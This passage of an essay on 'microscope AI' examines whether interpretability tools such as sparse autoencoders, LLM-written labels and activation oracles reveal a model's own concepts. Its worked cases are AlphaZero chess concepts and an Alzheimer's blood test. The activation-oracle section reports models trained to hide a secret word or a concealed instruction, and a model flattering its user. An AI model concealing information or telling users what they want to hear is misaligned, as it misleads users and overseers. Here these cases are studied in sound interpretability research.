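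Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict partly because their tests differ in strength. In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer together, so the test measures much finer distinctions. They also attribute some of the lost CKA trend to how Gröger and colleagues corrected for choosing the best pair of layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, similarity still rose with the size of the language model, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. But scientists who study a model's internals often hope to find distinctions that people have missed, and text and image models agree least on fine distinctions.

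Other recent work is also divided. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what models are converging to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more alike before training (a CKA score of 0.864) than after it (0.612), so much of their similarity may come from their shared design. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. This suggests that the models partly share statistics about which words appear together, which is less than a shared understanding of what the words mean.

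*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data. This reading fits the evidence better. It also implies that models trained on the same texts can share the same errors, so finding a feature in several of them would not be an independent check on a claim about the world.

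Two accurate models of the same planetary orbits relied on different concepts, which counts against any strong version of convergence. But predicting orbits may be too narrow a test. A model that also had to predict tides and the paths of cannonballs would have much more use for a general concept of force. This suggests that microscope AI will produce more recognisable concepts from broad models than from narrow ones, though that is a guess until someone trains such a broad model and examines its concepts.

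### Whether asking the model avoids the problem

When an oracle answers in human language, the model translates its own concepts into words, and the user receives only the result. Christiano and colleagues think it will become increasingly unclear whether capable language models are using words to explain what they represent (the direct translator) or merely to predict what a person would say (the human simulator).

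Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their transformer to predict forces, so its outputs were in Newton's terms, but the predicted forces followed no consistent law. No single prediction would have revealed that the model lacked a general concept of force. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues probed their longer-memory model, force fitted noticeably worse than the shape of the ellipse, which showed them that the ellipse suited the model better.

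Chatbots have an advantage over the planetary models because they learn from text that already contains human concepts, but they may still fail to apply a concept they have read about. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave three chatbots from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet around a sun and ten values of the strength of the gravitational force, without saying what the values measured. Most of the chatbots' estimates of the missing values were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. Newer models may well do better.

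A model's stated answer therefore has the same translation problem, and the problem is harder to notice. This matters little when the question uses familiar concepts and people can check the answer, and asking is then much quicker than searching the network's internals. But if the model relies on a concept that has no name, it has to express that concept in existing words, and a reader may never learn that anything was lost. A researcher who finds the same concept as an unlabelled feature at least knows that it still needs an explanation.

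## Experiments on how the reading tool shapes the result

An unlabelled feature also depends on the tool that found it. If two researchers apply tools of the same design to the same frozen model and get different features, some of what they report must come from the tools. Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders for this by training them on the same model with different random initializations and different numbers of features.

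### Why one model allows many dictionaries

An SAE's encoder and decoder each hold one direction in the model's internal space for every feature. The decoder rebuilds the model's hidden state h as a sum of its directions, each weighted by how active its feature is. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the activities. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activities.

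Training with the penalty favours dictionaries that rebuild h with low total activity, whether or not their features match quantities the model uses. Suppose part of h is the point (3, 4) on a plane, and every feature's direction has length 1. A dictionary with one feature along each axis rebuilds the point with activities of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ, while one with a single feature pointing at (3, 4) needs an activity of only 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Both rebuild the point perfectly, so if such points are common, training favours the single feature even if the model computed the two coordinates separately.

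*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do it with only one active at a time, so sparsity favours merging concepts in a larger dictionary.

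The random numbers that training starts from also affect the result. An SAE's loss has many separate low points, and the starting numbers help determine which one training reaches.

### Changing the random seed

The random seed fixes those starting numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the seed.

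Two dictionaries could contain the same features in a different order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one with a different feature in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured the similarity of two directions a and b as

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions led to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

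For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. For Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30%. Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart, but with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, so building a larger dictionary does not bring researchers closer to a single set of features.

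Many of the unshared features made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The algorithm paired it with a feature in the other dictionary that responded to characters inside longer words, with a similarity of just 0.10. A legal scholar who happened to train the other SAE might never have noticed the citation pattern, even though the pattern is real and the model is the same. The difference would come from the SAE, not from the model or any choice the scholar made.

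### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find "canonical units", their term for features that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

Their test of completeness, called stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers mostly counted a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. When they compared a dictionary of 1,536 features with one of 768 features, 657 features in the larger dictionary were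 new, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

To see whether features break down further, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given descriptions of the parts and asked to pick the original feature from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so these lists of parts are incomplete.

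Whether "Einstein" is one concept or a bundle of several therefore depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. This is sensible for engineers, but it means an extracted finding can reflect the researcher's purpose.

### What recurs across seeds

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more encouraging picture. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run:

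p = (number of other SAEs with a matching feature) / 95

The average was about 0.75. They classed 52% of features as stable (p of at least 0.95) and about 10% as unstable (p of at most 0.05). These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because the model and dictionary were smaller than those used for Llama, and partly because a match required only similar decoder directions.

Switching off stable features also damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than switching off unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often, so the researchers switched off four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features. The descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases or groups of related meanings.

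The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the model's internal space in every run, much as two people can describe positions on the same table using different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 32 dimensions, where they knew the correct features. They gave 80 features their own directions and squeezed 20 into a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a plane can cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

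The number of unstable features also depended on the SAE's design. On the same layer of GPT-2, SAEs with the older summed penalty had almost none, but they rebuilt the hidden numbers less accurately than TopK SAEs with about as many active features.

These experiments support the view that the model determines which regions of its internal space carry information, and often the main directions within them, while the SAE determines how finely to divide those regions and where to draw many of the lines. They rule out the view that an SAE simply lists the model's own concepts. A finding is therefore less purely the model's advice, but the tool can mislead a reader as badly as the model can. Finding the same feature across seeds is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if the penalty favours merging "blue" with "square", it may do so from every seed.

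### When different instruments agree

Biologists faced the same kind of problem with real microscopes. Allchin (1999), in *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?*, recalls that the philosopher Ian Hacking raised it in 1981 by asking whether we see through a microscope. Hacking, in *Microscopes*, notes that the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory in 1800, with good reason, because they mostly revealed distortions caused by their own lenses. As late as the 1860s, people debated whether some globules they saw, which were in fact artifacts, were part of living tissue.

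Hacking's main example of how scientists escape this problem is the study of dense bodies, small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. To find out whether the microscope was creating the dots, researchers fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the same squares with an electron microscope and then a fluorescence microscope, and the dots were in the same places. The two instruments rely on almost unrelated physical processes, so Hacking thinks it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both had produced the same false pattern. Richard Skaer, who ran the experiment, had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts, but he changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the pictures.

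A defender of microscope AI can reasonably reply that features deserve the same trust when different tools agree on them. But two SAEs trained with different seeds share an objective, so their agreement rules out an accident of the seed but not a bias in that objective. A better comparison would look for the same concept, on the same inputs, with a tool that makes different assumptions, such as a probe trained on human-labelled examples. Even then, both tools might look only for single directions, and they could agree while missing a concept that is represented in another shape. Work cited by Leask and colleagues found that GPT-2 appears to arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example.

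Hacking also stresses interfering with the specimen, not just looking at it. A biologist who injects fluid into part of a cell and watches what happens becomes more confident that the part is real. Researchers can similarly switch a feature off and check whether the model's output changes as their description of the feature predicts. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that removing stable features makes GPT-2's predictions worse overall, which is evidence that the features matter but not that anyone has described them correctly.

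The makers of the metal grid drew it at full size and then shrank it, so they knew what a good microscope should show. The artificial data with 80 separate features and 20 crowded ones tests SAEs in the same way, and it shows that they are accurate for some kinds of structure and unreliable for others. Researchers who use an SAE on a protein model don't know in advance which kind they are dealing with.

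Bas van Fraassen does not accept Hacking's conclusion even for ordinary microscopes. As Larraín (2024) describes his view, people who use a microscope can claim to see only images and may stay agnostic about whatever is too small for the naked eye. Researchers could treat features the same way, using a feature to come up with an experiment without believing that the model contains the concept on the feature's label.

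Agreement between tools also supports claims only about the model. Hacking admits that agreement is not conclusive, since people can see the same illusory puddle on a hot road from several positions. A model's mistakes about proteins are harder to rule out by comparing tools, because the mistakes are part of the model and every accurate tool should find them. *Experience generalized*, which criticises Hacking for comparing microscopes with human sight, holds that an instrument's authority comes from an unbroken physical connection to its object. A probe has that connection only to the network it reads, so for a claim about proteins, the second instrument has to examine proteins.

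### Labels written by a language model

131,000 features are too many to study by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels, which makes each label one model's description of what is inside another. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini passages that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it for an explanation that fitted them.

Paulo and Belrose scored labels with a detection test, in which a language model is given a feature's label and predicts which passages activate the feature. They used 100 passages that activated it and 100 that didn't, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average label scored 0.72, and a quarter scored below 0.62. The typical label therefore misses a good deal of what its feature responds to.

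A high score can also be misleading. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights. Very few of the features were stable, but automatic labels could still score highly on detection, probably because even a random network responds in a regular way to particular words, and a label can describe that response correctly. Such a label would be true of the network without describing anything the network had learned about language.

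These labels are a mild form of model advice. The labelling model selects which pattern to mention and has to describe it in existing words, which can hide the differences that a name like "sentiment-M" is meant to preserve. But the reader can check the label against the passages without relying on either model. Nobody will do that for a whole dictionary, though a researcher can do it for the few features that a decision depends on.

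### Models that answer questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, introduced a method that trains a language model to answer questions about a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without using a dictionary. Suppose a model is instructed to talk like a pirate. The researchers record its activations during a conversation, feed them to a second model called a decoder, and train the decoder to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the right answer because they know the instruction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, another company's language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers, and it is uncertain how well the decoder's skill carries over to other cases.

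Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders of this kind on more varied material. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, with a small set of extra weights that the researchers train. Its prompt contains placeholders, and at each one the researchers add an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

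The fraction rescales v to the same length as h. The training set had about a million examples. Some used the LatentQA questions, some used yes-or-no questions such as whether a film review is positive, and in the rest the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the activations.

They then tested the oracles on models that concealed information. In one test, they used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading internals. In another, a model followed an instruction that it would not reveal. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool.

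In the hardest test, the researchers taught a model facts, such as a favourite food, about 100 invented people, then gave it only a person's name and asked the oracle about the facts. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for copies without the special training. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles were built from versions of the models that had not learned about the invented people, so at least some of the information must have come from the activations.

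### Whose knowledge the answer contains

That last test exists because of a problem that *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found in earlier decoders. If a model reads the words "United States", a decoder may recover those words from the model's activations and then supply "dollar" from its own memory. The answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the first model knows the currency.

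Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B the original text and the question, but no activations. It averaged 64% on questions such as what a country's currency is. A decoder that was trained on LatentQA's data and given the activations also averaged 64%. With a Mistral model, the copy without activations did better than the decoder, at 68% to 61%.

The researchers also taught a model about people with invented names and attributes, which no decoder could guess. The decoders scored 0% on every question. In a reversed experiment, the decoder had learned the invented facts and the model under study had not. The decoder trained on LatentQA's data gave the invented answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, while a faithful decoder would have given none. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses probably account for some of these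 answers, but the decoder was still attributing to the model facts the model had never learned.

This resembles the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator in ARC's diamond example, except that the decoder replaces the model's beliefs with its own rather than a person's. Karvonen and colleagues later showed that more varied training reduces the problem, but Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that activation oracles still often invent details. They replaced the LatentQA questions with ones harder to answer from the surrounding text and supplied activations from several layers. Together with some smaller changes, this raised the score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 represents guessing.

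Their work also shows that results can depend heavily on how people use an oracle's answers. On one test, an oracle had to judge whether a model was telling its user what the user wanted to hear. The oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "no". But the internal scores it gave to "yes" and "no" were much more informative than its written answers. Given one flattering case and one honest case chosen at random, the scores would rank them correctly about 83% of the time.

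Asking repeatedly also helped. On the secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. The ten answers came from the same oracle, so they were not independent, and the researchers could calculate the 94.3% only because they already knew the words. Someone looking for unknown facts about proteins would have no such figure. The oracle doesn't provide one either, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that its answer is plain text with no sign of how certain it is.

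### Whether users are consulting an oracle again

Someone who asks an activation oracle a question and acts on the reply is consulting an oracle in the ordinary sense. A model chooses what to say and how to word it, and the user cannot see how it arrived at the answer. Karvonen and colleagues compare their tool to a black-box question-answering system and warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low. The wording of the question can also influence the answer. For example, asking "What is this person's favourite food?" encourages the oracle to name a food whether or not the activations contain one.

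Some of that influence is avoidable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a decoder that never sees the user's question and must put into words whatever the activation contains. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reviews other recent methods, in which one network turns an activation into text and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards text that makes the reconstruction accurate. This is the SAE's reconstruction requirement applied to sentences instead of features, and it probably allows many solutions for the same reason. One advantage over training on users' ratings is that the reward doesn't depend on how a reader reacts.

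The two kinds of oracle also answer questions about different things. A user asks an ordinary oracle about proteins, and an activation oracle about the state of a model that has learned about proteins. Researchers can test the activation oracle's answer by training a probe for the concept it mentions, or by changing the activation and watching the model's output. If they do, they are using the oracle only to decide where to look. If they don't, the user has to trust both the model's knowledge of proteins and the oracle's reading of the model, either of which may be wrong.

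People who favour microscope AI want to avoid asking a powerful model questions because it might mislead them. But an activation oracle is normally a lightly retrained copy of the model it reads, and it might keep whatever made the original untrustworthy. Using a weaker model that people already trust would solve this, but when Li and colleagues trained Mistral to read Llama's activations, it answered only between 0% and 20% of questions correctly, depending on the topic, compared with between 41% and 84% for a copy of Llama. Karvonen and colleagues cite work in which models interpret the activations of different models, though less well than their own. Until models get better at reading other models, a laboratory that is unwilling to question its most powerful model has little reason to question an activation oracle made from it.

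## Two findings put to use: chess concepts and a blood test

A laboratory that trusts neither its model nor the tool that reads the model can still test a finding against evidence from outside both. Two studies differ mainly in whether the researchers did this. In one, chess grandmasters studied ideas that researchers had found inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and the researchers graded the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's own moves. In the other, a company found a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease inside a model of human DNA, then tested it on people from a separate group.

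### Looking for chess ideas that people lack

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network judges positions and suggests moves, and a search uses those judgments to explore how a game might continue. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts corresponded to representations in the network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not.

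The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one. An idea that only the stronger version had learned was likely to be advanced.

For each position, the search gives a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it considers worse. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's representation of the board t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its representation at the same point in a worse line. The researchers looked for a list of numbers v, which they call a concept vector, that solves

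minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the line AlphaZero chose. For plans that prevent something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Minimising the sum makes most of the numbers zero, which keeps the concept simple. (A list made up entirely of zeros would also meet the condition as written, so a working version has to demand some minimum gap.)

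This is a convex optimization problem, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best solution overall. The method therefore avoids one weakness of sparse autoencoders, whose features can change depending on the random numbers used to start training.

Schut and colleagues searched two late layers of the network, because AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions there than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters'. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report something similar for a different chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy was only 50–65% in its deeper layers. The later layers of both networks therefore seem to be the better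 place to look for unfamiliar ideas.

The search produced far too many concept vectors, so the researchers filtered them twice, first for teachability. They took an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained this "student" to copy the final version's choices in some of those positions, then tested it on others. They kept a concept only if what the student learned carried over to the new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

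The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

AlphaZero was the standard at each of these stages. The researchers defined the concepts by its preferences, used an earlier version of it as the student, and judged novelty using its network's representations of human games. A concept that grandmasters understand well but rarely get to use can still pass the novelty filter. But passing the filters does show that a concept helps predict AlphaZero's moves.

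### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's lines of play for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
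|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

(The journal article gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points that it reports fits 16.)

The percentages make the gains look more precise than they are. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle and the third by two. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers to 24, and the first grandmaster accounts for almost half of that increase.

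Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because with these counts it should be at least about 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

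What the grandmasters learned is less clear, because the study had no control group that studied other AlphaZero games instead. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. A grandmaster who noticed that the obvious attacking move was usually wrong could gain several points without learning any particular concept.

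The AI students did have a comparison group, which trained on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less than the students that trained on a concept's positions. But the students that trained on a concept's positions also did better on random positions, so some of what they learned was more general than the concept. The same could be true of the grandmasters.

A larger problem is that the study judged answers against AlphaZero's own move. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), a grandmaster had to find that move, and it did not count if the reasoning behind it was wrong. The researchers vetted the positions by having AlphaZero play them out against itself. They also removed positions whose answers appear in tablebases, which are databases of endgames that computers have solved completely. That left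 no positions with a perfect answer from a source outside AlphaZero.

Players scored a point for choosing AlphaZero's preferred move, even if that move was a mistake. One grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's moves "practically definitely a wrong move", and the scoring could not show whether the grandmaster was right. The test therefore measured how well people learned to agree with AlphaZero. The experiments on over-reliance also measured how often people agreed with an AI system, but they included cases in which the system was known to be wrong, and this test did not.

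There is good reason to think AlphaZero was usually right, because it has shown in games against outside opponents that it plays far better than any human. But those games test AlphaZero as a whole. They don't show that a particular concept vector describes a sound idea, or that a grandmaster who adopts the idea will win more often.

Players can check some of the material. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move, while AlphaZero moved it to g5. Black then attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, and it retreats to e3. The position now differs from the grandmaster's only in the pawn on h6, which weakens the defences around Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice would lose. A strong player can work through this line on a board and see why it works without trusting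 AlphaZero.

The concept that supposedly links this puzzle to others is much harder to check. Schut and colleagues describe it as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but admit that it is not clear exactly what the examples have in common for AlphaZero. The grandmaster who studied the concept got none of four puzzles right beforehand and two of four afterward. So far, the only way to decide whether a new position is an example of the concept is to run AlphaZero's search and network and compare the results with the concept vector.

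The grandmasters saw the moves AlphaZero would play, without labels or explanations, and nothing from inside the network. The researchers used the internals to choose the puzzles, but the solutions were AlphaZero's outputs, which an oracle would also have given. So in this well-known example of learning from a model's internals, the grandmasters learned from a carefully chosen set of the model's answers.

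An outside test would not be difficult, because the researchers published the puzzles. A different chess engine could rate the moves that new players choose before and after the lessons. In a better test, players would take the lessons and then play out the positions against opponents of equal strength, while a second group did the same after studying AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. If the first group won more, the concepts would be useful for chess, regardless of AlphaZero's evaluation of the moves.

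### From a DNA model to eleven measurements

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists who interpret a model should compare their description with the phenomenon they want to understand, as well as with the model. The chess study compared the grandmasters' choices only with the model's, while the blood-test study compared a description with patients' diagnoses.

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Some of these pieces carry methyl groups, small chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained a model called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of such data, each standing for one letter of DNA or one methyl group. The company then trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from Pleiades's representations, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had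 the disease, and the two groups were similar in age and sex.

Prima Mente had a working classifier but did not know which signals the classifier used. According to *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a customer story from Goodfire, Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could validate any of them and move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Goodfire sells tools for studying the insides of models, so it had a commercial interest in a good result.

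The analysis appears in Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026. Goodfire first trained probes on Pleiades's last layer. The probes accurately recovered a DNA fragment's length and how heavily methylated it was, but were less accurate about where in the genome it came from.

To find out which of this information the classifier used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how strongly each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's disease. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths to detect cancer early, but nobody had studied them systematically in Alzheimer's.

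DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, so a common length for a fragment in the blood is 167 base pairs (letters), enough to wrap around one spool plus a short connecting piece. When Goodfire plotted Pleiades's representations of fragments, the points formed a U-shaped curve ordered by length, and the curvature changed around certain lengths, including 167. Goodfire used the curve to choose size ranges that might matter.

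It then built a much simpler test:

1. Calculate seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments in a size range, for each of 354 regions of the genome. This gives 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate measurements.
2. Rank each type of measurement across the regions within each person, to reduce differences caused by how laboratories processed the samples.
3. Draw 100 random resamples of the 81 people and select the most useful measurements in each. Keep those selected at least 90 times. Eleven remained.
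4. Combine the eleven in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

If x₁ to x₁₁ are the measurements, the last step calculates

P(Alzheimer's) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₁x₁₁))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. Goodfire calls this distillation: replacing a large model with a small one that keeps the part of its knowledge people have understood. Pleiades has 7 billion parameters, while the small model has 12, and a person could do the final calculation with a pocket calculator.

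The small model can diagnose a new patient without Pleiades, using fragment lengths that a laboratory measures by sequencing the DNA in a blood sample. Later changes to Pleiades cannot affect the result, and a doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis can see which measurements contributed to it. The grandmasters also play without AlphaZero's help, but nobody can inspect what they learned in the way they can inspect the small model's twelve numbers.

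This also makes the instability of autoencoder features matter less here, because a DNA fragment has the same length whether an autoencoder splits that information among six features or twenty.

### How much 0.78 is worth

Goodfire tested the small model on 25 people from OPTIMA, a separate group that differed from the first mainly in age, in how doctors had made the diagnosis, and in how the samples had been collected and sequenced. It reports the results as AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph of true alarms against false alarms at every possible cut-off, but the number has a simpler meaning:

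AUROC = P(a random patient gets a higher score than a random healthy person)

An AUROC of 1 means that every patient scores higher than every healthy person, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, for example, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 ways to pair a patient with a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the model ordered about 122 of those pairs correctly. The share of correct diagnoses could differ from 78%, because it depends on where doctors set the cut-off.

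| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are wide because there are only 25 people. The data are consistent with a fragment-length test that is anywhere from barely better than guessing to excellent. With 200 people, half of them patients, the same score would have an interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.84.

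The older kinds of measurement did badly, but their intervals overlap a good deal with the one for fragment length. The results favour fragment length without settling the comparison. An interval for the difference between two tests would be more informative, because every test ranked the same 25 people.

Even if 0.78 is accurate, the test would probably not be the best available. UNM Rainforest Innovations (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.877, in a different group of people, for a blood test that measures pTau217, a form of the protein tau. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that the FDA had cleared four blood tests for the disease by September 2026, and the ones it describes measure proteins such as tau and amyloid. A fragment-length test could still be valuable if it detected something the protein tests miss, but Goodfire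 did not check whether it does.

Goodfire also warns that its method shows what drives a model's predictions, which could be the disease or an accident of how people collected the data. Suppose one clinic let its patients' blood stand for longer before processing it. White blood cells in those samples would have more time to break down and release their own DNA, changing the mix of fragment lengths. A model could learn to recognise the delay, and an interpretability tool would correctly show that the model relied on fragment length.

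The second group of people offers some protection against quirks of sample handling, which are unlikely to recur in the same form at another site. It offers less against anything that commonly accompanies the disease, such as a medicine that many patients take. Goodfire also tried its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. This counts against the test picking up any degenerative brain disease, or something common to ill people in general. It doesn't rule out a cause specific to the care of Alzheimer's patients.

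Pleiades influenced the test mainly through its features, which led Goodfire to concentrate on fragment length, and its representations, which suggested the size ranges. One of those ranges covered fragments too short to go fully around a protein spool, and measurements that used it were unusually common among the final eleven. The 354 regions came from published research on cell types, and the Oxford patients' data determined which measurements were kept and how much each one counted.

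A test on new patients also tests what Pleiades contributed. If Pleiades had suggested useless size ranges, the small model would most likely have scored worse on the 25 people. Measuring agreement with AlphaZero could not reveal a bad suggestion from AlphaZero in this way.

Goodfire said in January that validation in larger groups was under way. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the finding remains a promising hypothesis supported by one small independent test.

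### When the origin of an idea stops mattering

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) gives a reason to think that doctors would not be following the advice of Pleiades if the larger studies succeeded. It uses an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they establish whether it is true. For example, if a chemist gets an idea from a dream and tests it, other people can accept the experiment without assessing the dream.

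Philosophers often worry that scientists cannot justify conclusions from a neural network they don't understand. Duede thinks this worry applies mainly when scientists treat the network's output as a finding, as they may when a network predicts the shape of a protein. If they only use the network to decide what to investigate, they can justify the conclusion by other means, without needing to understand the network.

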